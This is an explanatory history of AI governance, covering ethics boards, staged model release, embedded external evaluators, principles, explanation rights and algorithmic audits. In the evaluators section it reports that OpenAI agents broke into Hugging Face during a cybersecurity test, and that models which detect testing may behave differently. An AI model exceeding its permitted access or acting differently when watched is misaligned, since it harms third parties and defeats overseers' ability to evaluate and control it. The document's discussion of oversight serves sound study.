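On 30 March Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, said he would not serve because he did not think the council was the right forum for him. On 1 April a group of employees published a letter demanding James's removal. By 5:30 pm New York time, 855 Google employees and 143 other people had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). The number of employees who had signed passed 1,000 the next day. On 3 April Piper's *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart* (2019) reported that petitioners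 also wanted Gibbens removed. On 4 April Google cancelled the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment". Common Dreams (2019) reported the organisers' final count as more than 2,300 employees and 300 outside supporters.

The council never met, which one member, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, thought was a real loss. Bryson (2019), in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, explained that the council would have spent a whole day at its first meeting testing a facial recognition policy that Google had drafted. The company had looked for people who would criticise it bluntly but listen. She argued that technology companies could not just wait for legislation, since their own policies affected everyone in the meantime.

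### What the boards lacked

Bryson may well have been right that the council would have improved the facial recognition policy, but replacing James and Gibbens would not have fixed the council's design. Google chose all the members and expected to set at least the first topic. Walker's announcement gave the council no right to see internal documents or question engineers, and no power to delay a product. According to Futurism, the members were not paid. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quoted Kelsey Piper's suggestion that a better board should publish specific recommendations, and that Google should say whether it had followed them and why. That would have made ignoring the advice embarrassing for Google, though still possible.

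DeepMind's board formally had the power that Google's council lacked, but only over a technology that did not exist yet. DeepMind's founders would also have been judging their own work. The health panel could speak publicly about an existing product but could not give orders.

Companies also hired ethics staff, who should have had easier access to information than an outside board. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States, including engineers, product managers and researchers, who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years.

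The interviewees had often managed to add ethics checks to the process for releasing a product, or to get engineers to use tools and documentation they had designed. Changing the product itself was harder because they had no authority over it. They depended on support from senior managers and on personal relationships with product teams, who had deadlines to meet. They found it particularly hard to argue about harms that had not happened yet. They did best when they could present a problem as a legal risk or a product defect, which left little room for ethical concerns that were neither. Earlier interview studies that Ahlawat and colleagues discuss also found a gap between companies' principles and their products.

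So the lack of power over products was common well beyond DeepMind and Google. The interviews are weaker evidence about the other two faults, because the interviewees were employees rather than members of an outside board, and 26 people's accounts cannot show how often companies overruled their ethics staff. A company can choose to give a board real power, as Meta did when it agreed to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on whether to remove individual posts from Facebook and Instagram. But that promise covers decisions about users' posts, which are much easier to reverse than a product launch.

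### A publication rule that lasted

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal published in February 2018 by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, had more lasting influence on the companies than any of these boards. Its 26 authors, including Bryson, came from universities, non-profit groups and OpenAI. They worried that criminals and hostile governments would use published research, and asked whether researchers should always release everything.

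They suggested two alternatives for further study. Researchers in especially risky areas could assess the danger before publishing, then decide how much to release. Developers could also keep a program on their own computers and let people use it remotely, under terms and conditions, without handing over the code. Developers could then limit how fast anyone used it, which would make large-scale abuse harder, and take legal action against people who broke the terms.

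OpenAI tried the first idea a year later. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing English. It published only the smallest version because it feared people would use the full one for spam, impersonation and fake news. The smallest version had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and the full one had 1.5 billion. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases it gave outside researchers access to study the risks. It also looked for signs of misuse, and by November it had found no strong evidence of any.

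There is good evidence that the GPT-2 decision came from the 2018 report. Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote the report and also signed the GPT-2 announcement. OpenAI had also warned in its April 2018 charter that it would publish less for safety reasons.

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Withholding the model also gained less time than OpenAI had planned. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. A staged release gives people time to prepare only while nobody else can build the same model, and a model can't be recalled once it is public.

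Remote access avoids the second problem. In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a much larger successor, only through an online service with a waiting list. The company said this let it cut off harmful uses and brought in income it needed. The practice probably spread because, unlike an ethics board, which could make a company give up a product, keeping the model on the company's own computers protected its business as well as the public.

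In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had leaked it online. The leak showed that choosing users carefully is not enough if they get a copy of the model. In April 2026 Anthropic, which Amodei and Clark co-founded, kept its Claude Mythos Preview model on central servers and offered it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Companies keep some other models for internal use only.

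Assessing models before release also became routine, and outsiders began to take part. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it launched in 2023, but the company has decided which groups to invite and when.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to check the company's safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. Both companies also signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators.

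The case for moving evaluators inside AI companies was that testing a finished model comes too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it. Whether that is safe depends partly on how well the company monitors the model, which outsiders can't see. A model that can detect that it is being tested may also behave differently.

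Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a non-profit evaluator, in October. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. These are the main terms:

| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Redaction | Duration and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with company equipment, workspace and employee-like access to internal tools | METR publishes its assessments; Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Ongoing, as long as Anthropic grants access |
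| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people; agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | Apollo Research publishes reports and can explain the limits on its work | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Four months; OpenAI must agree to any extension |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; selected tests and records | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models | OpenAI can have non-public information removed | Six weeks from early December; a larger assessment planned for 2027 |
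| OpenAI with METR and with Goodfire | A scope agreed with each | Each publishes independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Pilots; OpenAI must agree to any further phase |

The terms for Anthropic and METR come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The other terms come from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

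No law obliges either company to keep the evaluators. In September 2026, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and that METR had too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies to be independent. In the terms it published a month later, Anthropic partly answered this complaint by giving up its veto over METR's reports, but it can still end the arrangement. Anthropic has compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners, because they work for a regulator with legal powers.

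Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much the terms of a review matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They saw only the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

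METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed sixteen days later. This time METR had extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. By contrast, Google's council never reached the point of disagreeing with Google in public, and nobody outside DeepMind and Google could tell whether DeepMind's board had ever expressed any disagreement.

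OpenAI's programme is more limited. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. But Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

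Several researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The commentator Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomed the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. Apollo Research wanted evaluators inside companies partly because the worst risks may appear before a model's release, but Transluce must leave results from that stage out of its public report. The committee can read those results, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment. Neither Transluce nor METR can stop a company from releasing a model, a power Tutt's proposed agency would have had.

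## 2015–2021: Statements of principle, and their passage into law

Google's 2018 AI principles were one of dozens of such lists that companies, governments and campaigners published in the second half of the 2010s. Almost anyone could write one, because doing so didn't require access to a company's products.

### From an open letter to Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute began with an open letter about research, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January 2015 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The signatories included DeepMind's three founders, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and many leading computer scientists. They wanted more work on making AI systems reliable and useful to society, in law and economics as well as computer science. They did not ask for regulation, and signing committed them to nothing. Musk soon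 gave the institute $10 million for a research programme, as Galef (2015) reported in *January 2015 Newsletter*.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers chose their principles. They compiled a list of opinions on managing AI from published reports, then revised it after surveying the attendees. At the conference, small groups discussed the draft, added principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed everyone on each version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

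The high threshold probably favoured wording that few people could object to, but some still signed with reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle that nobody should make strong assumptions about the limits of future AI. But it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, and he was much more worried about job losses.

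The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) range from testable requirements to general hopes. An inspector with access to a system and its records could check whether it complies with the principle on failures: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." An inspector could also check whether people can access the data they generate, or whether a court's software gives explanations that a competent person can audit. Other principles would need a threshold before an inspector could check them. One requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve themselves, but nobody defined "strict".

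It is hard to imagine how anyone could inspect for compliance with the principle that "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." The principle of shared prosperity also does not specify who should do the sharing. The principle on avoiding a race does apply to a specific group, teams developing AI, who should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. However, few AI safety standards existed in 2017.

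California's legislature endorsed all 23 Asilomar principles in August 2018. The resolution, *ACR 215* (2018), had 73 sponsors, and nobody in either house voted against it. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote historic but conceded that the principles were not enforceable.

In 2023 the Assembly passed a nearly identical resolution, the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), by 74 votes to none. Its last recorded action is referral to a Senate committee. The official analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023), lists two bills that would have had practical effects. One would have created a state office to guide government use of AI, and the other would have regulated automated decision tools. Both had stalled in committees that review spending. The resolution was popular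 partly because it cost nothing and wasn't binding.

### Rival texts

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) counted 646 words in the Asilomar list and 108,092 in the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which IEEE published in 2019 after two earlier drafts. IEEE wrote mainly for designers and later turned some of its ideas into voluntary technical standards, including one on measuring how transparent an autonomous system is.

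The Université de Montréal led the work on the Montreal Declaration. Hagendorff compared 21 texts and found that only this one addressed democratic control of AI. Access Now and Amnesty International launched the Toronto Declaration in May 2018. It focused on discrimination by machine learning systems and relied on human rights law, which already bound governments.

The Universal Guidelines for AI, from October 2018, came closest to the language of a statute. The Public Voice, a coalition organised by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in Washington, used them to propose two bans that a legislator could have copied into a bill with little extra drafting. One would forbid all institutions from profiling people in secret. The other would forbid "unitary scoring", in which a national government gives each resident a single general-purpose score.

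### Counting the principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, checked whether all these writers agreed. They searched four web pages that collected statements of principle, went through up to 200 Google results for each of six search terms, and followed references from one text to the next. By April 2019 they had 84 documents, 88% of them published after 2016. Two researchers coded the texts and sorted the contents into 11 principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

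The documents often used the same word for different things. Transparency, for example, could mean publishing source code in one document and explaining a system's limitations in another. Data protection offices and non-profit groups were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Some aims also conflicted. Reducing bias may require larger and more varied datasets, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. Jobin and colleagues searched in only five languages and found no document from an individual African or South American country, so the agreement they found was largely among richer countries.

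Hagendorff's smaller comparison gave similar results. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of his 21 guidelines, and he noticed that the most popular topics were those engineers could address with a technical fix. Only two guidelines covered whistleblower protection. He also mistakenly wrote that none of the 21 discussed existential threats. His sample included the Asilomar Principles, and Principle 21 of that document mentions "catastrophic or existential risks".

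Neither study measured whether anyone had to follow the principles. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, came closer. It presents a database of 634 soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019, about 30% of which publicly mentioned some means of enforcement or implementation. Staff training or an internal committee was enough to count, so that figure overstates how many programmes anyone had to follow. It also covers every kind of soft law. Only 158 of the programmes were sets of principles, according to *Soft law 2.0*, and the share that mentioned enforcement or implementation could be higher or lower among those.

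### The charge of ethics washing

In 2018 Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, warned of "ethics washing", in which companies talk about ethics to avoid regulation. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a text that dates from 2018, quotes his view that people had come to treat ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option. Hagendorff argued that companies' guidelines suggested to legislators that no specific laws were necessary. Google had recently asked for more concrete laws, but he found its requests vague. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Müller compared the label "ethical" with "green", and expected powerful companies to resist any binding rule that threatened their business.

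Soft law can work even when an industry adopts it to avoid regulation. *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video game publishers, who created a rating system to keep the government out of their industry. Soft law can also work well when someone controls something others want. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* gives the example of top academic journals, which publish stem cell researchers only if they show that they follow agreed standards. No one has that kind of control over a company that writes its own principles. In February 2025, Google removed its promise not to build AI weapons, and no outside body could stop it.

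The main defence of principles is that they prepare the ground for law. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) distinguishes "hard ethics", which lawmakers can use as a foundation for rules, from "soft ethics", which guides people in matters the law does not cover. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) describes a sequence that fits this defence, in which soft law dominated at first and binding rules came later. But legislators might have acted without the principles, perhaps even sooner. Better evidence would be wording from the early texts that appears in the laws, or people who worked on both.

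### Following the words

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, is the most likely link between campaigners and legislators. In May 2018, according to the OECD (2024), one of its committees agreed to form an expert group on AI principles. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions and campaign groups joined. The *List of participants in the OECD Expert Group on AI (AIGO)* includes Marc Rotenberg, the head of EPIC, and representatives of IEEE, DeepMind and the union federation UNI Global, all of which had published their own principles or helped to write them. The OECD drew on the group's work for the principles it adopted on 22 May 2019. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the signatories as the 36 members and six other countries, including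 Argentina and Brazil.

The OECD principles of 2019 probably took one phrase from the Universal Guidelines, which give people a right to know "the factors" and "the logic" behind an AI decision about them. The OECD principles use the same words for what people need to understand to challenge a decision, and Rotenberg was in the expert group. European law already contained the idea. The data protection directive of 1995 gave people a right to know the logic of certain automated decisions, and its replacement, which has applied since 2018, kept the word "logic". The campaigners borrowed this language from the law and brought it to countries that had no such rule.

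The OECD text's clearest influence on binding law was its definition of an AI system. In 2019 the OECD defined one as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Congress used almost the same words in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 closely follows a version that the OECD revised in 2023 because, according to its preamble, legislators wanted to match the work of international organisations. Legislators needed such a definition, since Scherer had found no usable one in 2016. But a definition protects people only when a law attaches duties to it, and the American act mainly coordinates research.

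UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its own recommendation in November 2021, with the support of 193 member states. It opposed using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The European Union has banned social scoring since February 2025, though its ban was influenced more by the EU's own expert group than by UNESCO and covers companies as well as governments.

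California legislators acted before the OECD adopted its AI principles. In September 2018, weeks after endorsing the Asilomar Principles, they made it illegal to use a bot to sell something or influence a vote while hiding that it is a bot.

The Asilomar Principles had less visible influence on law. The privacy principle resembles rights that the EU had already enacted in 2016. The principle on catastrophic risks resembles a 2025 California law that requires the largest developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to publish a safety plan and follow it. California's legislature had earlier endorsed the Asilomar Principles, but the law's supporters presented it as a response to an expert group that the governor had convened after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024.

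By December 2026 the main ideas had reached these positions:

| Idea | Early source | OECD or UNESCO | Binding law |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can learn the reasoning behind a decision about them | Universal Guidelines | Both | EU data protection law, which is older than the principles |
| People know when they are dealing with a machine | The European Commission's ethics advisers, 2018 | Both | California since 2019, for some bots; the EU since August 2026 |
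| Governments do not give residents a general score | Universal Guidelines | UNESCO | The EU since February 2025 |
| Developers plan for catastrophic risks | Asilomar | Only in general terms | The EU since August 2025 and California since January 2026, for the most capable models |
| Everyone shares in the wealth AI creates | Asilomar | Both, as an aim | No duty in the AI Act |
| Developers cooperate to avoid a race | Asilomar | Not in the OECD principles | No duty in the AI Act |

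The ideas that gained legal force are specific about who must act and what a regulator or court can check. Sharing AI's wealth would require decisions about tax and welfare that no AI regulator could make. Avoiding a race is difficult because competition law restricts agreements between rivals and each company has an incentive to let the others slow down first.

The table supports both sides of the argument about ethics washing. If companies hoped that principles would prevent regulation, they failed in Europe, where the AI Act became law five years after the OECD text. They had more success in Washington, where Congress had adopted the OECD's definition but had passed no general law requiring companies to follow the OECD's principles.

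### The principles in 2025 and 2026

Statements of AI principles have become less common. According to *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026), the non-profit AlgorithmWatch collected more than 165 guidelines and then closed its inventory, partly because companies were issuing fewer of them. Governments still use soft law for new problems. In June 2026 the White House invited companies to submit unreleased frontier models for a federal review, which the Federation of American Scientists called a textbook example of soft law.

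The OECD and UNESCO texts remain non-binding. The OECD revised its principles in 2024. UNESCO helps governments assess how ready their laws and institutions are for AI, but the assessments do not test the AI systems people encounter. The United States was not a member of UNESCO when the recommendation was adopted. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

American government agencies have unevenly applied the principles their country signed. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces what happened to the idea that people should know when an agency uses AI to make decisions about them. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to notify people and let them opt out. Its April 2025 replacement dropped both requirements but kept human oversight, appeals and the public inventories of AI systems. An earlier review cited in the paper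 could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements from public records. Agencies may have carried out others without publishing evidence that outsiders could check.

Gaikwad and colleagues also read 49 documents from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. In its framework, North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom an AI system may affect. The framework also states that it creates no enforceable right, so a resident who isn't notified cannot use it to demand notice.

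## 2016–2023: Impact assessments, audits and the right to an explanation

Someone who learns that a computer helped to refuse them a loan or a job still doesn't know why, or whether the program treats other people the same way. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers proposed a remedy for each problem. Individuals would have a right to an explanation after a decision, and an impact assessment would require an organisation to study a system's likely effects before using it.

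### The right to an explanation

The dispute over explanations concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and applied from May 2018. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), Goodman and Flaxman predicted that people would be able to ask for an explanation of any algorithmic decision about them. Article 22 restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone, and other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its global revenue, whichever is greater.

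Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued that the GDPR contained only a limited "right to be informed". The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears in the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not usually binding. Article 22 mentions only the right to involve a human, express a view and contest the decision. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, accepted that no article was called a "right to explanation", but thought the articles on meaningful information created one.

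*Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) found the GDPR unclear about how specific the information had to be. A lender, for example, might have to explain why it rejected a particular applicant, or only describe its scoring model in general terms. France already had a clearer law for decisions by public bodies. Since 2016, it had entitled people to learn which data about them an algorithm used and, where appropriate, how much weight each factor carried, even if an official made the final decision.

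Edwards and Veale also doubted that explanations would achieve much. Few ordinary people use their existing right to see their data, and an explanation of one person's case cannot reveal a bias that shows up only across thousands of cases. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right that is too hard to use gives the illusion of a remedy. They wanted more attention paid to measures that apply before a decision is made, including impact assessments.

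The EU's Court of Justice has since sided mostly with supporters of the right to an explanation. In December 2023 it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so a credit agency cannot avoid the rules by leaving the final refusal to the lender. In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to know which of their personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used, and how.

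The company could describe how different data would have changed the result, but handing over the algorithm would not be enough. Wachter and Mittelstadt had helped develop a similar idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A lender might, for example, tell a rejected applicant what income would have qualified them for the loan. If a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

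The right to an explanation is now binding across the EU, but the Austrian customer had to go to court over a cheap phone contract. Her case lends some support to Edwards and Veale's point about the burden on individuals.

### AI Now's procedure

The AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, wanted public agencies to do more of the work themselves. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, borrowed from American environmental law, which makes federal agencies study a project's effects before they go ahead. Their procedure had five main steps:

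1. The agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system, then discloses each system it uses or plans to use, including its purpose and reach.
2. It assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm, and plans how to deal with any problems.
3. It sets out how outside researchers will be able to examine the system once it is in use.
4. It invites public comments on all of this.
5. Members of the public can complain to an oversight body or a court if the agency hid a system or overlooked a serious problem.

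The agency would complete the first three steps before committing to a system, and repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years. The rules would also cover gifts. The data analysis company Palantir had donated software to the New Orleans police, and the donation made the software less visible to the city council. Suppliers would have to give up any claim to secrecy over test results and evidence of discrimination.

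The GDPR also required assessments of risky data processing, but organisations did not have to publish them or let outsiders check them. AI Now's version relied heavily on outsiders, because the agency would define which systems were covered and assess its own. The definition could be so broad that it covered spell-checkers, or so narrow that it missed software that assigned children to schools.

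Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, explained that regulators found the environmental model attractive because harm from AI, like pollution, can affect many people at once and be hard to trace to a cause, which makes it difficult to sue. But she warned that this kind of regulation tends to assume that a system will go ahead and only needs adjusting. AI Now had wanted the public to be able to stop a system.

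### New York's task force

New York City tried to start with the first step, disclosure. In 2017 James Vacca, a council member, proposed making city agencies publish the source code of their decision systems. The council instead passed a law creating a task force to recommend rules, and the mayor appointed it in May 2018. Its members included Meredith Whittaker, who wrote the AI Now report with three others.

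The task force could not obtain a list of the systems the city was using, and the law gave it no power to demand one. It therefore did not examine the systems, and its November 2019 report made general recommendations on how the city should manage them. A 2022 city law required agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, and requires each department to assess a system before using it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* attributes the assessment questionnaire to best practices and consultation. The questionnaire shares its name with AI Now's proposal, but that is only weak evidence that one came from the other.

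As of May 2026 the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, it can deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum for risk, puts the system into one of four levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in 2023, attaches these duties:

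| Level | Score | Expert review | Public notice | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | None | A computer may make it | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | A computer may make it | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and a published description of the system | A person must make it | The department's deputy head |
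| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | Notice and a published description of the system | A person must make it | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

A department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. At every level it must test for bias, monitor the results and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for example, a department reported on a tool for managing the workload of employment insurance staff. The department said that the tool analysed large data sets to sort and prioritise cases, and that officers would still recalculate a claim if the claimant asked about it. Its answers produced 30 points for risk and 29 for precautions.

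The 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire had a maximum of 126 points for risk and 46 for precautions. If the department used that version, it needed 37 points for precautions to get the deduction and fell short, so its risk score stayed at 30. That is 24% of the maximum, which puts the tool in Level I. At that level, the department did not have to consult an expert or tell claimants that the tool was helping to decide whose file came first. Three more risk points would have put the tool in Level II, where both are required.

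So a few answers can matter a lot, and the department gives the answers itself. Under the instructions, staff who do not know an answer are to choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk can reduce the department's duties.

Canada publishes the final assessment but has no equivalent of AI Now's comment period. People can challenge a decision about themselves more easily than the assessment behind it. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*, participants asked for stronger oversight, better assessments and a public register of systems.

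### New York's hiring audits

After its task force, New York City regulated private employers' use of software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. Employers must have the software independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that they use it.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. If the software gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. American regulators generally treat a ratio below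 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

Missing data on sex or race can change the result. Suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and none advanced, the women's rate would fall to 40 out of 120 and the ratio to 0.67. If all 20 advanced, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, 83% of which lacked the sex or race of some applicants. They did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants lacked this data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure was 28% if those applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others.

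Some audits were of little use for other reasons. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and at least one audit used randomly generated scores. An employer can also publish an audit based mostly or entirely on other companies' applicants.

Few employers published anything. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies with the same program can therefore have different duties, and each company decides whether the law applies to it. An employer that conducted an audit might also prefer a fine of up to $1,500 a day to publishing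 evidence that could help someone sue it for discrimination.

New York's enforcement agency did little to find out which employers should have complied. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, and 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the agency. The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

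The law did have some effect. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the software even though nobody was enforcing the rules. That may have protected applicants from a biased program, but the recruiters they faced could have been equally biased. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

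A high score in Canada requires a department to consult experts, keep a person in charge or get permission. An employer in New York could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, unless someone acted under a different discrimination law. Canada's design is stronger on paper, but the directive alone is not evidence that Canadians get fairer decisions. Canada also had the easier task, because it was directing its own departments, while New York had to regulate private companies that could conclude the law did not cover them.

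### Congress, federal agencies and Colorado

Members of Congress proposed impact assessments for companies across the United States in the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* says the Act would have applied to companies with many users. The bill's sponsors introduced new versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but none had become law by December 2026.

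The White House could impose duties on federal agencies without Congress. In December 2020, it ordered them to list their uses of AI, and a 2024 memorandum added impact assessments for systems that could affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum that replaced it in April 2025 kept the assessments. It gave agencies a year to bring high-impact systems up to its minimum standards or stop using those systems, though officials could grant waivers.

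On paper, this is closer to Canada's approach than to New York's, but federal agencies have a poor record of showing that they follow such rules. The review that Gaikwad and colleagues cite could verify compliance with fewer than 40% of 45 requirements. Those requirements came from earlier orders and legislation, so the review cannot show whether agencies follow the newer memorandum.

Colorado came closest to requiring impact assessments from private companies in general. Its 2024 AI Act covered important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Companies would have had to assess their systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026.

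Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in court, and the US Department of Justice supported the challenge. A federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the replacement removed the duty of care and the annual assessments but kept duties to disclose information and maintain records. The state attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

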